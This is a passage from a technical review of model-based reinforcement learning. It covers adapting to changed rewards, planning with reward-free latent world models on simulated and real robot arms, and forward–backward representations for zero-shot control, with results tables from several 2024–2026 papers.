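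These tasks suit the method. Random actions are enough to explore them, and the arm needs only about 25 steps to reach a target. Only the reward changes, so the distances the agent learned at the start remain valid. If a wall appeared, neighbouring states might end up far apart, and the agent would have to learn the distances again.

### Separate models for separate regions

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead. Its agent explores at random, groups states with similar rewards, and gives each group its own model and store of experience. In every run, the agent found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else.

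The agent also trains a classifier to recognize rewards that don't fit its past experience. When the reward at T1 drops to 1, the classifier detects the change. The agent then empties the store for that group and retrains only that group's model. It keeps using all three models to update its values, so the new information can spread to the rest of the environment.

Three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as one. A smaller version shared everything except the part that predicts rewards, and used about as much of both as an ordinary agent. Both versions adapted much faster than LoFo in Mountain Car and the image grid. The smaller one also did so in PlaNet and Dreamer.

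Alver and colleagues found similar results in two harder versions of the test. One adds random noise to every reward, and the other also makes the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2. The version of the method that needs fewer resources freezes its dynamics model when it detects a change, so it never learns that the zone has become slippery. It can still succeed because an agent outside the zone should now avoid it. The slippery test is therefore weak evidence that the method can handle changes in dynamics.

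Grouping states by reward also suits this test unusually well, because the entire T1 group changes at once. Suppose two charging stations both give a reward of 4 and only one breaks. An agent that grouped them together would discard the stored data for both, including valid data about the working one. LoFo would be more likely to keep that data if the stations were far enough apart.

### Why relabelling is easier

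In Plan2Explore's tests, relabelling gave the agent the new reward for all its old experience. In the LoCA test, relabelling would change every stored 4 at T1 to a 1 and leave the 2s at T2 unchanged. That would remove the interference without causing forgetting, and the agent could train a new policy from states all over the environment. Instead, the agent in the LoCA test must itself notice the change, decide which old data are now wrong, and apply the new information to states it is not visiting.

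A poor LoCA result therefore doesn't mean that an agent's knowledge of the dynamics is useless for new rewards. The LoFo experiments are good evidence of this, because they mainly corrected which experience DreamerV2's model learned from, and the agent then adapted with its policy training method unchanged. At least in this environment, outdated or forgotten rewards seem to have been the main obstacle.

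### Newer agents

There seem to be no published LoCA results for the main agents of 2025 and 2026, such as Newt and Dreamer 4. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, from October 2026, still relies on Wan and colleagues' results for PlaNet and DreamerV2. It also points out that the LoCA test resets the agent after every episode, so the test doesn't show how an agent would cope with one continuous stream of experience.

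The nearest recent test changes the dynamics instead of the reward. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to control a walking robot and then altered the strength of its motors. They compared agents that kept up to a million steps of experience, only the latest 10,000, or a deliberately varied selection. The average returns after the change were:

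| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Full and half strength alternate | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Old data hurt performance when the change was permanent and helped when the old conditions came back. So DreamerV3 has much the same problem as DreamerV2, in that keeping old data can interfere with learning but discarding it loses information. Giving less weight to experience that the model predicted badly did not help after the permanent changes, so prediction error alone was a poor guide to which data were out of date. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent can apply a local discovery to places it is not visiting, because weaker motors affect the robot's movements everywhere and the agent continues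 to experience the whole task.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) also studies DreamerV3 agents that retrain themselves after the dynamics change, and leaves reward changes for future work.

Newer experiments also suggest that correcting the model may not be enough. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examines Dreamer-type agents that learn a series of tasks and never empty their buffers. Their models still predicted rewards well on old tasks, but their policies could no longer perform those tasks. With the model frozen, ordinary training in imagination did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training the policy to imitate its own imagined behaviour restored the skill in all three, using the same imagined data and no new experience.

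## Planning with models learned from recorded data without rewards

An agent that keeps exploring can correct its world model when a plan fails. A model learned from a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this second chance. In return, the recordings may already exist, nobody has to label them with rewards, and a planner can use the finished model without a policy or value network. To change the task, the user changes only the quantity that the planner minimizes. (Dreamer 4 also learned from recordings, but its recordings included labelled successes for every task.)

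In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared planning with a learned model to methods that learn policies from the same recordings. Their planning agent is called PLDM, for "planning with a latent dynamics model".

### How PLDM learns and plans

PLDM's encoder h turns the first observation of a recorded sequence into a latent state. A predictor then takes the recorded actions one at a time and predicts the latent states that follow. If ẑₜ is the prediction for step t and h(sₜ) is the encoding of what the recording really shows at that step, training minimizes

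Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − h(sₜ)‖².

There is no decoder and no reward predictor, so this objective alone would allow the useless constant encoder described earlier. To prevent such a collapse, PLDM adds a penalty for each number zⱼ in the latent state:

max(0, γ − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)),

where Var is the variance across training examples and ε is a tiny constant. The penalty is zero once the number varies enough, and close to γ if it is constant. The encoder could still cheat by copying one varying quantity into every position, so another penalty discourages correlations between the numbers. A small extra network also has to work out each action from the latent states before and after it, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever the actions change.

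To reach a goal image g, PLDM samples 500 action sequences, predicts where each leads, and gives each the cost

Σₜ ‖h(g) − ẑₜ‖.

It averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with low costs, much as Rajeswar and colleagues' planner does. It then carries out the start of the plan and replans from the new observation.

### Good data, bad data and new mazes

Sobal and colleagues built 23 datasets from two simple navigation environments. In the first, a dot moves through two rooms connected by a door and has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. Of the five rival methods, four (HIQL, GCIQL, CRL and GCBC) learn a policy for reaching a given goal. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, along with a policy that can move in any direction in that space. HILP belongs to the same family as forward–backward representations,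 which handle new rewards without predicting step by step.

With 3 million recorded steps, the success rates were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Good data | Good data, but no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

When the recorded data was good, planning with PLDM performed worst of the methods compared. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the other methods can benefit from the efficient routes in the recordings, while PLDM uses the recordings only to learn what actions do.

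Planning compared better with the other methods as the data got worse. With only a few thousand steps of training data, PLDM succeeded almost half the time, more than any other method. When the recordings were only 16 steps long, the goal-reaching methods failed because they choose their practice goals from within a single recording, and crossing the environment takes about 90 steps. PLDM and HILP could still combine what they had learned from separate recordings. They also did best with recordings of random movement, in which the dot mostly stayed near its starting point.

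PLDM had an advantage in these tests, though. Sobal and colleagues tuned its learning rate and the weights of its loss terms separately for each two-room dataset, but used mostly default settings for the other methods.

The second environment tested whether agents could reach goals in mazes they had never seen, after learning from a million steps of random movement in 5 to 40 small mazes. PLDM did best, even when it had learned from only five mazes, and the other methods got worse as the new mazes became less like the old ones. The paper plots these success rates but doesn't list the numbers. On a single familiar maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the new layouts caused the failures.

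Some of this advantage may come from the network rather than from planning. PLDM's predictor for the mazes is a small convolutional network, which calculates what happens at each place from the area immediately around it. If it learns in one place that a wall stops the ball, it can apply this wherever a wall appears.

### Running away instead of reaching a goal

In all of these tests the agent had to reach a goal. Sobal and colleagues also tested the models trained on good two-room data, without further training, on the opposite task of avoiding a second dot. This dot chased the agent along the shortest path, and the agent had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away from it for 100 steps.

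For PLDM, they only reversed the sign of the cost. The chaser's position took the place of the goal, and the planner now looked for actions that led as far from it as possible in the latent space. For HILP, they reversed the direction in which the policy moved. They left out the four goal-reaching methods, since a policy that can only approach a given state has no way to avoid one. (Someone could give such a policy a distant point as its goal, but then a separate program would be deciding where to run.)

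PLDM escaped the chaser more often than HILP and kept farther away from it. It transferred zero-shot to this new objective even though the model's observations never included the chaser. Each plan treats the chaser as stationary, and PLDM corrects for its movement by replanning at each step.

However, the new objective was easy for the model. Like reaching a goal, escaping depends only on the dot's position, which the latent state already had to represent. The test also needed no reward labels or reward predictor, because the new cost was the old one with a minus sign. A reward for something the old tasks never required, such as moving at a constant speed, would be more demanding. Sobal and colleagues also didn't train an agent specifically to escape, so we can't say how close PLDM came to the best possible performance.

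### What planning cost

PLDM did worst relative to HILP when trained on recordings in which the dot never went through the door. It had to predict a movement absent from its training data, and succeeded in about a third of attempts. HILP succeeded every time, which Sobal and colleagues attribute to the structure of its latent space. A good latent space can therefore sometimes make up for gaps in the data that cause step-by-step prediction to fail.

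Planning was also slow. PLDM took 13.44 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. That is only 0.07 seconds per step, but the models were tiny and the task, moving a dot, was simple.

### Borrowing or learning the visual features

PLDM learns its encoder from the recordings alone. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses DINOv2, an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and keeps it frozen, which rules out collapse. DINOv2 divides an image into a grid of 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. DINO-WM learns to use the agent's actions to predict these numbers for later images.

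The planner samples action sequences, keeps those whose final predicted state is closest to the goal image, and samples again around them. This is the cross-entropy method, which most of the planners below also use. Zhou and colleagues trained three other world models on the same recordings, also without rewards, and planned with them too. In four of the six environments, they measured the percentage of goals reached:

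| Model | Maze | Two rooms | Arm pose | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| IRIS | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so without rewards it has little to stop its latent states from collapsing. Zhou and colleagues attribute its poor latent states to the missing reward signal. The zeros show that TD-MPC2's training method depends on rewards, but they don't measure how well a TD-MPC2 model trained on one reward would work for another. DreamerV3 was also at a disadvantage, since it normally acts with a trained policy.

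The choice of visual features made a large difference when the agent had to handle objects. DINOv2 can also summarize a whole image in one list of numbers. When this summary replaced the patches, success in the maze barely changed (96%), but success at pushing the block fell to 44%. The summary probably loses the block's exact position and angle, which would make this another case of the missing-information problem, here in an encoder trained without rewards.

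DINO-WM also worked when Zhou and colleagues moved the wall and door to new places, succeeding 82% of the time. It succeeded only 34% of the time with two block shapes that were absent from the recordings, but no other model exceeded 18%. All of these tests used new goal images, and none used a new reward function.

DINO-WM took 53 seconds to plan one sequence of actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) cut this to under a second, up to 48 times faster, by going back to a small encoder learned from the recordings. The encoder represents each image as 192 numbers. The full model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

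Its training objective has only two terms, the error in predicting the next latent state and a penalty against collapse, in which all latent states become the same. The penalty projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction differ from a standard bell curve. If every projection matches that curve, the latent states are spread evenly in all directions, so they can't have collapsed. The objective has one weight to tune, compared with six for PLDM.

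LeWorldModel beat PLDM and DINO-WM at pushing the block and moving a two-joint arm, but came slightly behind DINO-WM at moving a cube with a robot arm. It did worse than both in the simple two-room environment. Maes and colleagues suggest this is because the position of a dot has too few dimensions to match a 192-dimensional normal distribution. They found that images decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions kept the overall scene but lost fine details such as the angle of the gripper. They tested only new goal images, for which such details may not matter much, but a later reward could depend entirely on them.

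### Robot arms in new laboratories

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this approach to real robots. They trained a video encoder on 22 million videos and images, mostly from the internet. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the position of its gripper. The videos included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

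The researchers then used the model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on the same type of arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the videos, with no further training. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded behaviour and had learned from over a million robot trajectories before they fine-tuned it on the same collection of robot recordings. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory:

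| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though picking it up requires grasping it. The individual figures are uncertain because there were so few attempts, but the advantage over Octo is consistent on every task except simple reaching.

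For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues did some of the planning themselves by supplying three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot pursued these in turn for 4, 10 and 4 steps. The planner looked only one step ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each action, or nearly five minutes for the whole task. With only the final image, it would have been unlikely to grasp the object first, because the first movement towards the object may not make the scene look any more like the goal.

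The model was also sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot, and this is ambiguous if the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well for all the experiments. Using the robot in a new laboratory therefore required manual setup but no new training data. As with DINO-WM, each new task was specified by a goal image.

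### Why harmless prediction errors mislead a planner

During training, a predictor's error is measured on recorded actions. A planner compares thousands of actions that are not in the data and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose 1,000 possible action sequences would leave a cup 10 centimetres from its goal, and one would leave it 6 centimetres away. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. This is quite accurate for predicting a single recorded sequence. But the lowest predicted distance among the 1,000 poor sequences will be about 3.5 centimetres, so the planner will choose the good sequence only about one time in eight. A larger search makes the result worse, because with 10,000 poor sequences the planner will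 choose the good one only about 4% of the time.

Similar actions tend to produce similar errors, so real errors aren't independent. This can also hurt the planner, because once the cross-entropy method finds a group of actions whose outcomes the model mispredicts, it samples more actions like them.

An agent that is still learning can recover from this, because it tries the promising actions, sees them fail and trains its model on the result. A model trained only on fixed recordings keeps the error however often the plan fails. Replanning helps because each new image corrects the model's estimate of the current situation, but the model can still make the same mistake at the next step. In Zhou and colleagues' two-room environment, replanning raised the success rate from 74% to 96%.

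The planner can also avoid actions that the model's training data covers poorly. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training videos. Sobal and colleagues mention another method, MOPO, which uses disagreement between models to constrain its policy. Plan2Explore uses disagreement in the opposite way, to choose where to explore, but an agent that can't collect new data should avoid it.

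### Models that respond too weakly to actions

A model can also mislead a planner by predicting nearly the same future for every action. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, so successive latent states differ only by a small change δ. A predictor that ignores the action and repeats the current state has an average error of just

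E‖δ‖²,

but it gives every plan the same cost. Even a partial version of this problem can do a lot of damage. If the model in the cup example halved the difference between the good sequence and the others, with the same random errors, the planner would choose the good one less than 2% of the time.

AD-WM changes LeWorldModel in two ways. Its predictor estimates the change in the latent state and adds it to the current state. During training, extra networks infer the action from the current state and the predicted next state. If the predictor ignores the action, these networks can't infer it accurately, and the training loss stays high.

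Qiu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to move a cube, beginning with the gripper away from the cube. They also measured how well each model chose between plans. From the same starting point, they ran 300 action sequences in the simulator to find out what each would really achieve. They then calculated

regret = (c₃₀ − c_best) / (c_worst − c_best),

where c₃₀ is the lowest real cost among the 30 sequences the model preferred, and c_best and c_worst are the lowest and highest real costs among all 300.

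| Model | Prediction error (× 1,000) | Regret | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 2.72 | 0.074 | 3.7% |
| Predicts changes | 3.61 | 0.046 | 34.7% |
| AD-WM (predicts changes and recovers actions) | 4.27 | 0.029 | 52.0% |

The model with the lowest prediction error was by far the worst for planning. Each model has its own latent space, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but they clearly can't be used to choose a model for planning. How well a model ranked all 300 sequences didn't predict success any better. The planner builds on the few top-ranked sequences, so ranking the bad ones accurately matters little.

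AD-WM did better than LeWorldModel in four of five simulated environments and slightly worse in the fifth, pushing a T-shaped block (92% against 94%). On the cube task, INTACT, which outputs actions directly without searching, averaged about 67% from the same difficult starts. AD-WM clearly outperformed INTACT only when the cube started farthest from its usual positions.

Qiu and colleagues also retrained V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor with and without their changes and tested both versions on a real arm in their laboratory. With the changes, the arm succeeded in 32 of 45 attempts at basic pick-and-place tasks, compared with 19 of 45 without them. They didn't randomize the order of the attempts, and a person again supplied images of the intermediate stages. Both the simulated and real tests used goal images, so they don't show whether the same changes would help with a new reward function.

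### Scoring a goal-image planner by reward

Errors also build up when a model feeds its own predictions back in. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, trained their model on this directly. From three successive images, which together reveal velocity, world2vec infers a latent state z. It then learns a rate of change f and repeatedly applies

z ← z + Δt · f(z, a)

for 10 to 40 steps, with a penalty for the error at every step. The model has only about 300,000 parameters and learns from random movements.

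Schmidt and colleagues compared its planning with two agents trained on each task with that task's reward. The table gives the average reward out of 1,000 and the share of variation in the real latent states that each model could predict one second ahead.

| Agent | Trained with reward | Variation predicted after one second | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| world2vec, best version | no | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |
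| LeWorldModel | no | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |

On two of the three tasks, a model trained without rewards was about as useful as agents trained for the task. It failed on the third, balancing a pole on a moving cart. TD-MPC2 scored highly despite poor predictions, which is consistent with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's earlier finding that a good policy and value network can keep scores high even when the model is poor.

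The planner was scored by reward but never received a reward function. Before planning began, the researchers translated the reward into images of the desired result, such as the pendulum upright and at rest, and gave these to the planner. For Reacher, where the tip of an arm has to touch a target, they calculated which arm position would do this and rendered an image of it.

All of these planners could use a reward directly if someone relabelled the recordings and fitted a reward predictor, as in Plan2Explore. But this could be much harder than reaching a goal image. The distance to a goal usually changes a little with every action, so it gives some guidance even to a planner that looks only one step ahead. If the reward is 1 when a drawer is open and 0 otherwise, every one-step plan from across the room has a predicted reward of zero. Without a value network to estimate later rewards, the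 planner scores moving towards the drawer no higher than moving away from it, even if its model of the room is perfect.

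## Forward–backward representations: new rewards without step-by-step prediction

To pursue a distant reward, an agent needs to know which states eventually lead to it. It can learn much of this before it knows the reward, by predicting how often a given policy will visit each kind of state. Once it is given a reward function, the agent can produce a policy in seconds, without search or training on imagined experience.

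### Successor features

Suppose the reward is always a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, and only the weights w change between tasks. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of those features,

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁) ],

if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The policy's value under any weights is ψ(s, a)ᵀw, which means multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results.

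For example, take a robot that collects cans and bottles, with γ = 0.9. Route X yields a can on each of the first two steps and a bottle on the third. Route Y yields nothing on the first step and a bottle on each of the next two.

| | Cans | Bottles | Value if both are worth 1 | Value if a bottle is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route X | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.81 | 2.71 | 4.33 |
| Route Y | 0 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 1.71 | 5.13 |

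When bottles become more valuable, the robot can tell that it should switch to route Y without simulating either route again.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combined this calculation with a rule for choosing between stored policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. But a third route that the robot never learned might be better than both. Later methods therefore train a network to represent a family of policies, one for each weight vector z, along with their successor features. Given a new reward, the agent uses linear regression to fit the weights to some states labelled with their rewards, then runs the matching policy. With perfect training, this policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

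*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is also possible for other rewards. As in the earlier worst-case analysis, a small error in the fitted reward causes little loss in the agent's performance.

Choosing the features is the hard part. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that an agent's coordinates x and y describe its position in a maze perfectly but make poor features, because a weighted sum of them can reward going farther in some direction but not stopping at a point in the middle. On a ring of n positions, by contrast, the features cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) are enough for the agent to reach any position optimally.

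### Learning the features and the policies together

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features in advance. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy π_z. Forward–backward (FB) representations approximate it by

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) · ρ(s′),

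where ρ(s′) is the share of the stored data at s′. The networks F and B each output d numbers. Roughly, F summarizes where the agent is heading, and B summarizes how agents get to s′.

To turn a new reward into a task vector, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over its stored data:

z = E[ r(s)B(s) ]

The value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, s′)r(s′) over all states s′. Substituting the approximation for M turns this into F(s, a, z)ᵀz. The policy π_z takes the action that maximizes this number. If the approximation is exact, no change of action can improve the policy, so it is optimal for the new reward.

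Suppose four states appear equally often in the stored data, and d is 2. The charger has B = (2, 0) and reward 1, a puddle has B = (0, 2) and reward −1, and the other two states have reward 0. The task vector is then (0.5, −0.5). If F is (3, 1) for going left and (4, 3) for going right, left has value 1.0 and right has value 0.5, so the agent goes left. Going right would increase discounted visits to the charger from 1.5 to 2, but it would also increase those to the puddle from 0.5 to 1.5.

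Training needs no rewards. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random z, a recorded step from s to s₁, and an unrelated stored state s′. It adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to s′ from s match γ times the predicted visits to s′ from s₁ onward, plus one visit if s₁ is s′. The policies improve at the same time, so the agent already has a policy for a reward's task vector when that reward is specified.

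A user who knows the goal can also write the task vector directly. B(g) is the vector for reaching g, B(g) − λB(p) is for reaching g while avoiding p, and B(g₁) + B(g₂) is for reaching whichever goal is nearer. LEXA's goal images could not express the last two tasks. Touati and Ollivier show successful example routes for both but give no success rates.

### What the compression loses

F and B still encode how the environment works. In a finite environment, the exact visit counts for a single policy determine the transition probabilities. The visits from s equal the next-state probabilities plus γ times the visits from those next states, and one can solve these equations for the probabilities. Unlike a step-by-step model, FB never generates a sequence of states, and each of its predictions assumes a particular policy.

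In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact FB representation needs d to be at least the number of state–action pairs. They also show that if d is too small, the predicted values can have arbitrarily large errors for some rewards. The experiments below use a d between 50 and 256.

According to Touati and colleagues, compression works better for long-run visits than for single steps. A robot barely moves in one step, so the model has to tell every state apart from its neighbours, but most of these differences fade over many steps.

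The representation therefore tends to lose small-scale detail first. In a grid maze with d = 25, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. The blurring was much weaker at d = 75. A small d can also erase a reward completely. In the junction example, if L and R get the same B and appear equally often in the data, a reward of 1 at L and −1 at R gives a task vector of zero. This is the missing-information problem again, but here the information lost depends on how the agent can move, not on an earlier reward.

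### Tests on stored exploration data

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks: reaching goals in a maze, and four tasks each for a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The agents learned from fixed datasets that three exploration methods had collected. The researchers then supplied 10,000 reward samples for each robot task. "Zero-shot" is stricter here than in Plan2Explore's tests, because the agent may not train or plan after receiving the reward.

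The reference agent was TD3, a standard method without a world model, trained on the same data with the task's reward. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% on the data from random network distillation. The best successor features, from the graph Laplacian, reached 74%. The graph Laplacian gives states similar features if the agent can move quickly between them. Most other features, including those from autoencoders and transition models, worked well only in some environments.

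This figure isn't comparable with Plan2Explore's 81%, because Plan2Explore's reference agent could collect new data for each task, while TD3 had only the same recordings as FB. Gaps in the data can therefore hurt both FB and TD3 without lowering FB's percentage. On one of the three datasets, TD3 did very badly on all the quadruped tasks. The quadruped tasks are also a weak test of which features are best, because even random features did surprisingly well on them. All the environments were deterministic.

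### Meta Motivo

Exploration is much harder with a humanoid, because it has many joints and falls over easily. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) therefore trained FB with about 29 hours of human motion-capture data, which contained no actions or rewards. Their agent, Meta Motivo, trained in simulation for 30 million steps. A discriminator network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the human ones, and the agent received an extra training signal for movements that looked human.

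After training, the agent can take a reward, a pose or a motion as its task. For a motion, the task vector is an average of B over the next few frames, updated as the motion proceeds. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the agent on 45 rewards, each with a maximum score of 300, as well as 50 poses and 990 unseen motions.

| Agent | Average reward score | Poses reached | Motions tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
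| Trained separately for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Planner with the true simulator | 178.5 | 73% | not tested |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| Diffuser, a learned trajectory model | 85.3 | 14% | not tested |

On tasks specified by rewards, the smaller Meta Motivo model averaged 61% of the score of agents trained for each task. It did well at walking and running (87%) but badly at jumping (38%) and handstands (16%). Tirinzoni and colleagues say it does poorly on tasks far from the motion-capture data. That data thus solves part of the exploration problem, but it also biases the model towards tasks that resemble the recorded movements.

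Meta Motivo's behaviour may be better than its scores suggest. Human judges found its movements more natural than those of the specially trained agents in 83% of the reward tasks, and less natural in only 4%. They rated the two about equally successful.

Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds for a 300-step episode, including seven to compute rewards for stored states, while the planner needed at least 30 minutes. The planner matched the specially trained agents at walking and running but scored only 1% of what they did on the handstand. A likely reason is that it looked only 32 steps ahead, or about a second, and had no value network. Model errors can't explain the low score, because the planner used the true simulator.

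### Comparison with a learned world model

Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next state and used it with the same planner. On nine standing and walking tasks, this combination averaged 3% of the specially trained agents' score. They attribute the low score to actions unlike those in the data and to errors that accumulate over the plan, and suggest that the planner should have avoided unfamiliar actions.

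This is the most direct comparison of FB with a reward-free world model, but it is uneven. The world model learned from a fixed dataset of Meta Motivo's stored experience and motion-capture movements with added actions, while Meta Motivo collected its own data as it learned. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a version of FB offline on the 30 million steps from an online agent, it also did substantially worse than the online one. The planner also lacked the value network and the policy trained in imagination that Plan2Explore uses. So the result mostly shows that simple planning with a one-step model fails on an unstable body.

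In navigation tests by Sobal and colleagues, planning held up better than most policy-learning methods when the data was poor, which suggests that which approach works better depends on the task and the data. No published test seems to compare FB with a Dreamer-type agent that learns from the same reward-free data and trains its policy in imagination.

### Poor data and unstable training

FB also has difficulty with fixed data, because predicting long-run visits requires it to estimate what happens after actions its policies would take, even if the data doesn't include them. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the resulting errors in the values can cause policies to learn only to imitate the recorded behavior.

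Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, avoid part of this problem by using a world model's training objective. They train features to predict the next latent state from recorded actions, with a penalty that keeps the features of different states from becoming too similar. The agent then uses these features to learn successor features and policies. Jajoo and colleagues report that this matches or beats more complicated methods, and still works with low-coverage data on which earlier methods do poorly. Without the penalty, the features grew more alike during training and transfer was poor. This may explain why latent prediction was unreliable in Touati and colleagues' tests.

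Some of FB's errors also arise because F and the policies depend on each other during training. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by learning visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improving on that policy once. They give up the promise of optimal policies but report 24% better zero-shot performance on average across ten control domains.

### Instant policies and open-ended planning

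FB is most attractive when tasks change often and the agent has to respond quickly. It also spreads new reward information efficiently. In the LoCA test, for example, correcting the stored rewards at T1 immediately changes the task vector and the values everywhere else.

A one-step world model has an advantage when the environment changes. If a door closes, the model is wrong only around the door, but F is wrong at every state from which some policy would have gone through it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) addresses this by adding a network that encodes the current dynamics from a sequence of experience. This network will probably help mainly with changes that resemble those it trained on.

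Planning also allows objectives that FB can't represent. An instruction to spend equal time in two rooms, for example, depends on the whole pattern of visits and may not reduce to a sum of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to such objectives by searching over task vectors when the task arrives. The search gives up some of FB's speed, but it involves only a short list of numbers instead of long action sequences. Adjusting the task vector can also help with ordinary rewards. Jajoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved on zero-shot performance by 10–40%.

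Touati and colleagues acknowledge that learning FB is a bigger problem than learning a world model. FB has to summarize the long-term future for a wide range of policies, while a world model only has to learn single steps that don't depend on the policy. It is unclear how far FB will scale.

A planner could also combine FB with a world model by simulating H steps with the model and adding γᴴF(s_H, a_H, z)ᵀz to estimate the remaining return. This would give the planners in the previous section the long-run values they lacked, while the world model would capture the local detail that FB blurs.

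## Must a general agent hold a reusable model? A theorem and two tests

A forward–backward representation encodes its environment's transition probabilities, even though it never predicts a single step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, whatever its design. An outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities just from the actions the agent would choose for different goals.

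This does not imply that every general agent has a retargetable model, because an agent may not be able to use everything that an outsider can extract from its behaviour.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the true state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, it receives goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can contain a sequence of sub-goals, and it can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

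The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability P*, the agent must achieve it with probability at least

(1 − δ) · P*

for every goal up to depth n. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses its actions at random.

### Finding a probability from the agent's choices

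Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and a spring shuts it again each time. The robot's goal offers it two alternatives. It can press a blue button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. Once it starts pushing, it can't influence the result, so it should press the button with the better odds. The chance of at most k openings is

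Σᵣ C(10, r) · 0.3ʳ · 0.7¹⁰⁻ʳ, for r from 0 to k,

where C(10, r) is the number of ways to choose which r pushes succeed.

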